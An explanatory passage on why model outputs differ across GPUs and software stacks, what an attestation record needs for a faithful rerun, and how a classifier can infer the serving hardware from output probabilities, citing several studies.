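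A model's output can differ between GPUs with little change in accuracy. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran the same small model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which share an architecture. The output differed in about 58 per cent of calls, but accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point and the study's conclusions stayed the same. An auditor who expected identical text would have raised thousands of false alarms.

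The driver version in an attestation record is only part of the information needed for a rerun. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results when both runs used the same GPU product, CUDA toolkit, PyTorch version, serving program, attention software, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model. An NVIDIA token identifies the chip and the driver release, but none of the other items on that list. A hash of the container image would identify most of the software, and the record would also need to include the number format and the GPU count.

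Even that may not be enough. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that the same prompt, sent repeatedly to one H100 with no other requests in the batch, produced several different answers. The cause was NVIDIA's default attention software, and switching it off made the results identical. In one case, a word's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which changed the word the model chose.

Customers of ordinary APIs get much less information. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" for its server configuration, but that the fingerprint changes often and doesn't guarantee the same output.

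### Inferring the hardware from the output

The same rounding differences can help to identify a GPU that can't attest. A customer who rents the GPU can time its memory, as Alpay and Alpay did, but an API customer sees only the model's output. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, ran a model on known GPUs and trained a classifier on the probabilities the model assigned to its next words. They then used the classifier to predict which set-up had produced a new set of answers.

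| Test | Choices | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model on A100, A6000 and L40S, with two number formats and three attention programs | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Known model on L40 and A40 with the serving program SGLang | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Unknown model, number format only | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

The classifier's results are strong for models it has seen, and the first test needed only 256 requests. Collecting the training data took about 60,000 text tokens per set-up, which would cost under $3 at the API prices that Zhang and colleagues cite. On models it had never seen, the classifier could do worse than guessing, in a test that covered only the number format and not the GPU. The method therefore suits open-weight models, which a customer can run on rented GPUs for comparison, and it works only if the API returns probabilities.

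In tests with image models, Zhang and colleagues couldn't distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, and they list different CUDA versions on the same GPU as indistinguishable too. Changing the batch size also alters the probabilities, so each common size needs its own training data. A dishonest provider could defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the probabilities before returning them.
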